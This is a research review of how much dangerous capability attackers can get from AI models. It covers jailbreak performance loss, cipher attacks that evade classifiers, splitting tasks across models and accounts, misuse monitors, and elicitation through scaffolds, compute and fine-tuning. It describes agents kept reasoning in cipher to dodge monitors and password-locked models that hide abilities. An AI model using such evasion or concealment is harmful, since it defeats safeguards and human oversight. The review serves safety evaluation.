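| Strongest attack | 92–100% | Under 5% | At least 87% |
| Closest competitor | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% | 72–76% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third | 35–61% |
| Most others | Near zero | Varies | Near zero |

The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance at maximum thinking by just 2% across the five benchmarks. On questions like these, the helpful-only score slightly overestimates what an attacker can extract with that attack and greatly overestimates what one can extract with only complex ciphers, so the average loss of 7.7% is inaccurate for both cases.

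Better classifiers seem to have forced attackers who use ciphers to choose ones that reduce the model's ability more, because only complex ciphers still got through. But when Zhu and colleagues compared 135 versions of the strongest attack, they found no correlation between how well a version evaded the classifier and how much it reduced the model's ability (r = −0.07).

The 92% evasion rate represents 23 of 25 requests, so the true rate could be noticeably lower or higher. The test also recorded only whether the classifier blocked the exchange. If the model refused, the classifier would have had nothing to block, and the exchange would have counted as evasion. The last column of the table could therefore be too high for a production model that still has its refusal training.

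Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small 2023 model, 100 times each without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, their stricter grader rated at least one answer harmful. On a monitored service, though, 90 attempts also give the developer many chances to notice and ban the user.

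An earlier result from Anthropic shows how much the loss can depend on the jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, both of which break up the request and disguise the answer. The model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably develop methods that preserve more ability, and Zhu and colleagues' results, published four months later, support that warning. Not every attacker can find such a jailbreak, because the cost of finding one varies more than a hundredfold between frontier models, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026).

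### Long tasks and ciphered reasoning

A multiple-choice question needs only one short answer, but an AI agent carrying out an attacker's project must work through many steps, and a jailbreak can interfere with each of them.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of jailbroken agents, found little loss of capability. It includes 110 openly malicious tasks, on subjects such as fraud and harassment, and a harmless counterpart for each. Each task requires an agent to use two to eight simulated tools. With a single jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, respectively, a relative loss of about 6%.

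Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as relatively easy, so they might not show a loss that would appear on harder ones. The comparison also leaves out the 14–17% of malicious tasks that the jailbroken models still refused. With those included, the scores were 68.7% for Claude and 72.7% for GPT-4o. Even when GPT-4o complied, it sometimes did the task badly, for example by writing a respectful message when the task called for an insulting one. A jailbreak can evidently leave some reluctance that lowers the quality of the work, and tests with harmless questions cannot detect this loss.

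Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses in their own agent test. The agent had to complete open-ended biology tasks by using tools, delegating work to other agents and writing up an answer. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. They then tested nine of the jailbreaks on 30 tasks each. The mean relative loss was 40.0%, which lowers the average score to about 35%. The same model had lost only 8–15% on the single-turn benchmarks. Losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and all but one exceeded 10%.

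Ciphers explain part of the difference between short and long tasks. A model answering one disguised question can decode it and then reason in ordinary language. An agent produces a long record of its work, which a monitor can read. At first, Zhu and colleagues' agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest in plain text, where a monitor would have caught it, so they told it to keep its reasoning and its messages to other agents in cipher. They cite a 2025 finding by Guo, Sleight and Roger that models struggle to reason in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. If that weakness persists, monitoring an agent's reasoning makes an attacker's project harder to complete as well as easier to detect.

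Zhu and colleagues call the agent results preliminary for two reasons. First, the agents did not stay in cipher. Only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns complied, depending on the jailbreak, and a real monitor would have flagged the rest, so an attacker who had to hide everything might lose more than the estimated 40%. Second, Zhu and colleagues tried only one way of adapting the jailbreaks to agents, and a determined attacker might find a better one and lose less. The attack that had barely reduced performance on short questions reduced it much more on agent tasks, which they attribute to a conflict with the task's instructions and not to a loss of ability. They expect that an attacker would adapt the attack.

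Differences in what the agents had to do help reconcile the results of AgentHarm and the biology test. The AgentHarm template only had to overcome refusals, and the tasks were simple, whereas the biology tasks were open-ended and the agent had to conceal much of its work. A helpful-only model's agent score may therefore be close to what an attacker can get from a service with weak monitoring, but considerably overestimate what they can get where the developer monitors every step.

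### Direct comparisons on harmful questions

Most of this evidence comes from harmless questions, on the assumption that the loss would be the same on harmful ones. Anthropic's red-teaming programs come closer to a direct comparison because they give the same harmful questions to a protected model and one without safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a program in which participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no participant had submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half as much detail as an unrestricted model's. Nobody got answers to more than six questions at a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's. An unrestricted model's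 results would have greatly overestimated what these attackers extracted.

Cunningham and colleagues later used eight questions and found that the result depended on the safeguards. Four jailbreaks of an earlier classifier design produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of the unrestricted model's answers. No participant found a jailbreak of the final design that matched the unrestricted model's detail on all eight.

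These comparisons use the right kind of question, but they do not measure the jailbreak tax, because the published totals combine losses from classifiers blocking answers with losses from the jailbreak making answers worse. The scoring counts how many expected points an answer contains, so it measures completeness better than correctness. Anthropic counts an answer as harmful even if it has only half the detail of the unrestricted model's answer, so a jailbreak that halves an answer's detail does not make it safe by that standard.

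A better experiment would run the same harmful tasks on a helpful-only model with plain requests, on the same model with a jailbreak, and on the production model with that jailbreak. The difference between the first two results would show how much ability the jailbreak removes. The difference between the last two would show the combined effect of the production model's remaining reluctance, its classifiers, and any difference in skill between the versions. Souly and colleagues' Dolphin experiment and Zhu and colleagues' agent test each covered the first two conditions. Few outsiders could run all three on a frontier model, because they lack access to a helpful-only version. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to provide such access for this purpose.

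### What a developer can assume

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to reduce a frontier model's abilities when writing safety cases, the structured arguments that explain why a model is safe enough to release. A developer who wants to claim such a reduction should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold for other models but did not test this. The nearest thing to a replication is Cunningham and colleagues' test of two attacks, which also comes from Anthropic and also used a Claude model. The baseline in the single-turn tests is the safety-trained model answering harmless questions without a jailbreak, so the 7.7% is a loss relative to that model's own ability. In the earlier formula, A = H + d − j + e, it estimates j but does not measure d, the difference between the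 versions.

The advice is sound despite these limits, because assuming no loss is safer when the loss is unknown. This assumption will sometimes be too cautious, particularly for long projects under close monitoring. But a developer who subtracted 40% from an agent score based on the preliminary test would be assuming that attackers won't improve on a first attempt at adapting the jailbreaks.

When the jailbreak tax is small, a developer that elicits its own model weakly is also more likely to underestimate what attackers can extract. Opus 4.6 scored 85.9% on GPQA with no jailbreak and without maximum thinking, but averaged 87.3% under the 28 jailbreaks with maximum thinking. If a developer had tested an equally capable helpful-only version without maximum thinking and treated its score as an upper bound, an attacker using an average jailbreak and maximum thinking would have exceeded that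 bound.

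## Can attackers avoid that loss by splitting a task or combining models?

Attackers can avoid much of the jailbreak tax by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In one experiment, this raised a small model's score on a hard biology test from near chance to about half. Splitting mostly moves an attacker closer to the strong model's helpful-only score, but an attacker who combines models from several developers may exceed it, because each developer tests only its own models.

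### Why splitting needs no jailbreak

In a decomposition attack, the attacker divides a task, asks a model for help with each part and assembles the answers. In most of the studies, a weaker model that rarely refuses does the dividing and assembling. The strong production model receives only plain questions on subjects it will discuss. Because it doesn't have to decode disguised text, its answers should be as good as those any other customer would get.

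In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out that many malicious tasks combine hard but harmless steps with easy but malicious ones. An attacker can use a frontier model for the hard steps and a weak model for the malicious ones. The attacker benefits even if the frontier model's refusal training works perfectly, because that model never has to produce anything harmful.

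Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure an attack by what the attacker learns, not by whether the model gives a forbidden answer. They gave a small model multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer, both before (p₀) and after (p₁) it consulted a larger model protected by a filter. They define the leaked information as

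leakage = p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.25 to 0.9 counts as 0.9 × log 3.6 ≈ 1.15. Multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to cases where the attacker still doesn't believe the right answer. Rises from 0.001 to 0.009 and from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the first counts for a hundredth as much as the second.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker's model, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. It also triggered the filter less often (0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15). On chemistry questions, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. Glukhov and colleagues suggest the jailbreak did worse because it had to get a forbidden question past the filter and obtain a clear answer at the same time, whereas splitting gained something from each exchange.

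They also prove that any defense that guarantees a limit on this leakage must make the model less useful to legitimate users, who need many of the same facts, so better refusal training cannot remove that trade-off.

### How much a weak model gains from a strong one

Jones and colleagues tested pairs of models on 300 tasks in which an attacker wants working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time alone, or 3% when it divided the task and did every part itself. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Since dividing the task barely helped Llama alone, nearly all of the gain came from Opus's work.

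Pairs also did better than their members at producing explicit images, hacking scripts and tweets meant to manipulate simulated users. The gains were sometimes much smaller. The best pair wrote working hacking scripts 22% of the time, compared with 11% for its weaker member alone. GPT-4 graded the code and the scripts, and it may have made mistakes that a security expert would not. The experiments measured how much the pair improved on the weak model, but they didn't test a helpful-only version of Opus, so we don't know how far short of it the pair fell.

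Many older tests of misuse cannot measure this kind of gain because weak models already answer the questions correctly or because strong models don't refuse them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark without these problems. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write harder and more dangerous variations on existing questions, then kept only those that met three conditions: weak models got them wrong, safety-trained Claude models refused them, and three strong models that did not refuse them gave the same answer. About 1% of the variations passed, including 50 biology questions.

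The attacker's model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored close to chance on these questions alone. It could query the strong model up to 12 times per question. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly, using the best of four jailbreaks and an improved version of the splitting attack.

| Production model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
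| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, jailbreaks did better. Splitting brought modest gains on 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

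Some newer models remain vulnerable. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on two objectives, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon. An expert divided each objective into parts, and the models received the same parts in a single prompt, over one conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. Across 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% over one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions. Since the parts were the same each time, the increase suggests that the models refused less when they could not see the parts together, and refusals did make up a smaller share of the failures.

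But splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Isak and Dressman also counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the required components, so 37.4% overstates how often an attacker would get all of them.

Splitting also works for longer technical projects. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues gave ten hard cybersecurity exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which solved none alone. When it could delegate parts to copies of GPT-5.2 that were not given the overall goal, it solved 40%, or 37% when it also presented the parts as ordinary engineering work. Hiding the purpose reduced its success rate only slightly, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 40% for jailbroken agents. The two studies used different tasks and models, however.

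The strong model contributes less as the attacker's own model improves. GLM-5, a more capable open-weight model, solved 90% of the same ten exercises both alone and when it delegated disguised parts to GPT-5.2. On the biology benchmark, Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that a small uncensored Llama model gave more help than most safety-trained models, even when the questions were split into harmless-looking parts. An attacker has little reason to use a production model for tasks that a freely available model can do.

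### What splitting costs

Even if attackers split a task, the strong model may not help with every part. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the smaller questions in the biology test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. Some steps are hard to ask for without revealing their purpose, and if the strong model refuses them, the weak model has to do them.

Splitting a question can lose information even when the model is willing to answer it whole. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried splitting hazardous-knowledge questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly, and the attacker did worse than by simply asking. So splitting is useful for getting around refusals, but it isn't a general way to get more ability out of a model.

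The attacker also has to find a good way to split the task. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model with its refusals removed to split 491 programming tasks. Only 262 of the plans produced parts that worked and fitted together. In the fraud and cybercrime tests, the choice of split changed how actionable the help was by up to 2.86 points on the study's scale, while the choice of jailbreak changed it by only 0.03.

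Finally, someone has to check the answer to each part, because one wrong answer can ruin the whole task. In the cybersecurity exercises, software could confirm whether a solution worked, so the attacker's model could keep trying. Few checks in a laboratory project are as quick or cheap. A novice may not notice a wrong answer until an experiment fails, and even then may not know which part was wrong. Results from coding and cybersecurity could therefore overstate how well splitting a task works in biology.

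### Can split answers exceed the helpful-only score?

Suppose an attacker gets useful answers from a production model by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. The developer could ask the helpful-only version the same questions, in the same order and with the same scaffolding (the tools, instructions and helper models around it). Its answers should be just as good, unless removing the refusals damaged the model. The developer could also have the helpful-only version do the openly harmful steps, which the attacker has to leave to something weaker.

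With equal scaffolding, splitting a task should not take an attacker above the helpful-only score. In the earlier formula, A = H + d − j + e, splitting reduces j, the loss from getting around refusals. Some loss remains because the model may still refuse some parts and the attacker may combine the answers poorly. As j shrinks, the production model's refusals protect less, and the helpful-only score more accurately estimates what the attacker can extract.

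A made-up example shows how much depends on the steps that the attacker can't disguise. A task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. Seven are hard, and three are easy but openly harmful. The strong model succeeds at any step 95% of the time. The weak, unrestricted model also succeeds at easy steps 95% of the time, but at hard steps only 50% of the time.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Chance of completing the task |
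|---|---|---|
| Weak unrestricted model alone | 0.50⁷ × 0.95³ | 0.7% |
| Pair, strong model does all seven hard steps | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Pair, strong model refuses one hard step | 0.50 × 0.95⁹ | 32% |
| Pair, strong model refuses two hard steps | 0.50² × 0.95⁸ | 17% |
| Strong helpful-only model alone | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |

If all the hard steps look harmless, the pair does as well as the helpful-only model, and refusal training gives no protection. Each hard step that the strong model refuses roughly halves the attacker's chance of success. The example leaves out mistakes in dividing and assembling the task, which would lower the pair's chances further, and repeated attempts, which would raise the chances in every case.

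The argument fails if the developer's scaffolding is worse than the attacker's. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran each condition three times on a second set of 12 cybersecurity exercises. GPT-5.2 solved 44% when it received the whole task. When gpt-oss-120b split the task by a fixed plan and sent the parts to GPT-5.2, the pair solved 28%. When gpt-oss-120b chose each request after seeing the last answer, the pair solved 64%, although gpt-oss-120b could solve none of the exercises alone.

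A developer who had taken the 44% as a ceiling would have underestimated this attacker, who had 23 successes out of 36 instead of 16. Chance may explain part of that difference. GPT-5.2 was also a production model, so refusals could have lowered its direct score. The experiment did not include a helpful-only GPT-5.2 with the same step-by-step direction. That version might well have matched or beaten the pair, but a developer would have to test it with a comparable helper to find out.

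### Combinations that no developer tests

Equal scaffolding is harder to achieve when the attacker's other models come from competing companies. In the ten-step example, suppose a second company's model succeeds 99% of the time at four of the hard steps. If both strong models answer everything they are asked, the attacker's chance of completing all ten steps rises to 0.95⁶ × 0.99⁴, or 71%. That exceeds the first developer's helpful-only result of 60%, even though that developer tested its own model correctly.

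Tests on harmless questions give some idea of how much models complement each other. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 615 questions. Claude scored highest, at 88.4%, and taking the best of the three answers to each question would raise that to 92.8%. This is an upper limit for choosing among their answers, since an attacker would have to recognize the best one without an answer key. All three models did poorly on 7% of the questions, where choosing among them would help little.

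The gain could be larger for a long project, where one weak step ruins the result and one model may be much better than the others at that step. It could also be smaller, because passing work between models creates more chances for error. None of these studies compares a mixture of current production models with each developer's helpful-only model on the same dangerous task, so it is unknown how much more the mixture can do.

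Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test combinations of models and repeat the tests for as long as a product is available. A new release from another company can change what an attacker gains from a product even if the product's own model and safeguards stay the same, so the result of a helpful-only test can become out of date. A developer can pair its helpful-only model with the best open-weight models, but it will not usually have its competitors' helpful-only versions.

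### Linking the parts

A classifier that reads one request at a time sees little evidence of harm in a split task because each part looks harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After training on examples of both attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

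Looking at a user's history works better. When a larger model reviewed each user's most suspicious prompts together, the AUC for split questions rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But when thresholds were low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases, fewer than one flag in five was correct. A developer who banned accounts on that evidence would ban many innocent customers.

Timing is another difficulty, since a monitor has to intervene before the attacker has what they need. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. In 1,164 of these, the agent carried out a harmful task that had been split up, and half of those also included harmless requests. The best monitor had an AUC of 0.96, and several caught more than 90% of the attacks while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. But even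 the monitor with the best timing raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only half of the attacks.

Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag still stops the attacker, but it is triggered by behavior that many legitimate users share. A 10% false alarm rate would also be unworkable for a service with millions of users. *TwinGate* (2026), which covers anonymous traffic from many users at once, reports a false alarm rate above 10% for a simple monitor that reads a window of recent requests, and calls that monitor practically unusable.

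Isak and Dressman propose keeping a list of the components each user has obtained, such as a fake login page or code that sends email. The system flags a user who has collected a large enough fraction of what a known attack requires. Harmless sessions don't dilute the evidence because the system never removes components from the list. Experts must list each attack's components in advance, so the method could miss an unfamiliar attack. It also assumes that the attacker uses only one account.

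For attackers who use several accounts, as some real ones have, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They hid attacks in simulated traffic:

- With ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful, it caught 81–87% of the attacks while blocking 2–3% of harmless conversations.
- With a hundred times as much, it caught 66% while blocking 1.5%. A standard monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate.

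Real services probably have a far lower share of attacks than either simulation. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also show that monitoring across accounts becomes much less reliable when the developer cannot tell that the accounts belong to the same person. Identity checks can therefore affect how much an attacker extracts, even though they don't change the model.

A monitor can be useful even if it catches an attacker partway through a task. In the ten-step example, a ban after the strong model had completed five of the seven hard steps would leave the last two to the weak model. The attacker's chance of success would fall from 60% to 17%, the same as if the strong model had refused those two steps. The helpful-only score would then greatly overestimate what the attacker could do, as long as the attacker could not return under another name.

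## Can outsiders get more from a model than its developer did?

A helpful-only score is an upper limit on what attackers can get from a model only if the developer's testing brought out everything the model can do. If it didn't, outsiders can exceed that score, most easily by letting the model work for much longer than the developer did. People who have the weights can also train the model further. In OpenAI's 2025 study of its own open-weight model, such training and a web browser together added between 2 and 9 points to the helpful-only biology scores. Better scaffolding tends to add less once the developer's own scaffolding is competent.

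### What full elicitation involves

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, lists the main techniques for getting more from a model in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, choose the best of several answers, or run it in a scaffold that guides it through repeated attempts. They can also have several copies of the model criticize one another's work. A developer can go further and fine-tune the model on the subject of the test, with help from experts who supply good examples and recognize good answers.

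Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on improvements of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, covering models from 2023 and earlier. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more computation the developer would have needed in training to raise the score by the same amount. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Developers now teach models to reason at length and use tools before release, so an attacker in 2026 probably can't gain the same multiples again.

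How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes a developer that promises to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it is concerned about. The developer scored 75% on this point, partly because it did not state what resources it assumed those attackers had. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities without such details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration."

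### Better scaffolds

A poor scaffold can hide much of a model's ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Starace then tested five newer models on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. Each model was tested in three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, one in which the model wrote a full plan first, and one in which it took turns as planner, worker and reviewer.

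On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The simple loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

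METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found little difference between reasonably good scaffolds (METR 2026). It tested whether two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, would give models a longer time horizon than its own scaffolds did. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Companies had put a great deal of work into the commercial agents, while METR's scaffolds were fairly simple. Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex did better with GPT-5 in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that people usually check on these products as they work, while its tests run unattended.

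METR (2024) found something similar two years earlier in agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to the prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

Starace's figures are gaps between the best and worst of three scaffolds, so they indicate how much a careless test could miss. An attacker trying to improve on a careful test is more like METR, which found little left to gain.

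### More computation

Letting a model work for longer takes less skill than building a better scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget and, separately, the gain from the first submission to the best one.

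| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
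| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Testers already allow large budgets for software tasks, which may be why raising them further did little. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains on both it and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. On a separate set of 71 cybersecurity challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

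McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a score has leveled off by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here B is the full budget, y is the score at a given budget, and g is the rate of improvement in points per tenfold increase in budget. A g below 1 counts as a plateau. Suppose a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Then g = 3 / 0.301 ≈ 10, and an attacker who used 500 million tokens might reach about 73% if the trend continued. If the developer reported only the 63%, readers would not know that the score was still rising.

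Real cyber tests show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. One exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete solutions, even from models that could finish with a larger budget.

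The right budget also changes with each generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. AISI and the security company Irregular likewise found that newer models made better use of extra tokens on private cyber tasks. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do. But a model given a larger budget won't necessarily use it all. In *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, agents used more of a resource as their budget grew, but a shrinking share of the budget. A tester may therefore also have to push the model to keep working.

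How much an attacker gains from extra attempts depends on whether they can tell when one has worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it did not. Even the 9.3 overstates what a user would gain, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user without an answer key would not know which one to choose. Since an exploit is easier to check than laboratory advice, extra attempts probably help attackers more in cybersecurity than in biology.

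A score can also rise because the model has changed. AISI found that an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but later reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This gain came from a change in the model rather than from better elicitation, but it also means that testing an early helpful-only snapshot would underestimate what a later version can do.

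### What further training added to gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to search the web more effectively, and finally trained it on biology. The table gives the scores they reported after each step, in percent.

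| Version of gpt-oss | Long-form questions on biological threats | Tacit laboratory knowledge | Published protocols | Unpublished protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed (helpful-only) | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Plus web browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Plus biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

The original model refused all the long-form questions, so removing refusals accounts for most of the final score on that test. Removing refusals made little difference on the other tests, which look harmless enough for the original model to answer. Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge, and biology training added less than 5 points to any score. Some of the smaller differences may be noise.

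A developer who had tested only the plain helpful-only version would have underestimated this attacker by 9.0 points on the long-form questions, 8.7 on tacit knowledge, 5.7 on published protocols and 2.0 on unpublished ones. Browsing accounted for about half of the long-form gap and nearly all of the tacit knowledge gap. Attackers don't need the weights to use a search tool, so a developer should include one in any helpful-only test.

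Specialist training did much less for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Removing refusals couldn't help because the original model never refused these tasks. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Three other methods, including imitating a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. No version completed any of the longer simulated attacks without hints.

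Most of the failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Later models are much better agents, so the small gain for gpt-oss is weak evidence about how much the same training would improve them.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repeated attempts could take the model. They used a formula that allows for attempts failing for the same reasons:

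pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

As before, p is the chance of success on one attempt and k is the number of attempts. An α below 1 means each new attempt adds less than an independent one would. By this estimate, an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own machines, but that many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

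The final biology model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except tacit knowledge, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 as an "upper-bound proxy" for what attackers could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up their questions. This version of o3 could browse the web but had no special biology training, so OpenAI had done more to draw out the capabilities of its open-weight model than those of the model it used as an upper bound. People who can only send prompts to o3 can't train it either, so the difference matters less than it might seem.

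Even this study did not establish the true worst case. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the cyber scores are probably "lower bounds" because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple scaffolds among the study's limitations, and suggest that restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out of pretraining might add more than their method did.

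METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI before the release. By its count, OpenAI adopted five of its seven recommendations on elicitation, including all four it had marked urgent, but only two of six on additional tests. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and better-resourced actors were outside the review's scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and publishes the new weights. An attacker could download that improved model without the money or skill to create it.

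### How much training recovers a hidden ability?

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new or bring out an ability it already has but does not show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied the second case by hiding abilities in models. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each recovery method had missed. Nobody can measure this in an ordinary model, because its true limit is unknown.

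Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as programming and math. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as examples, performance often stayed well below the full level no matter how many they added. They note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude model.

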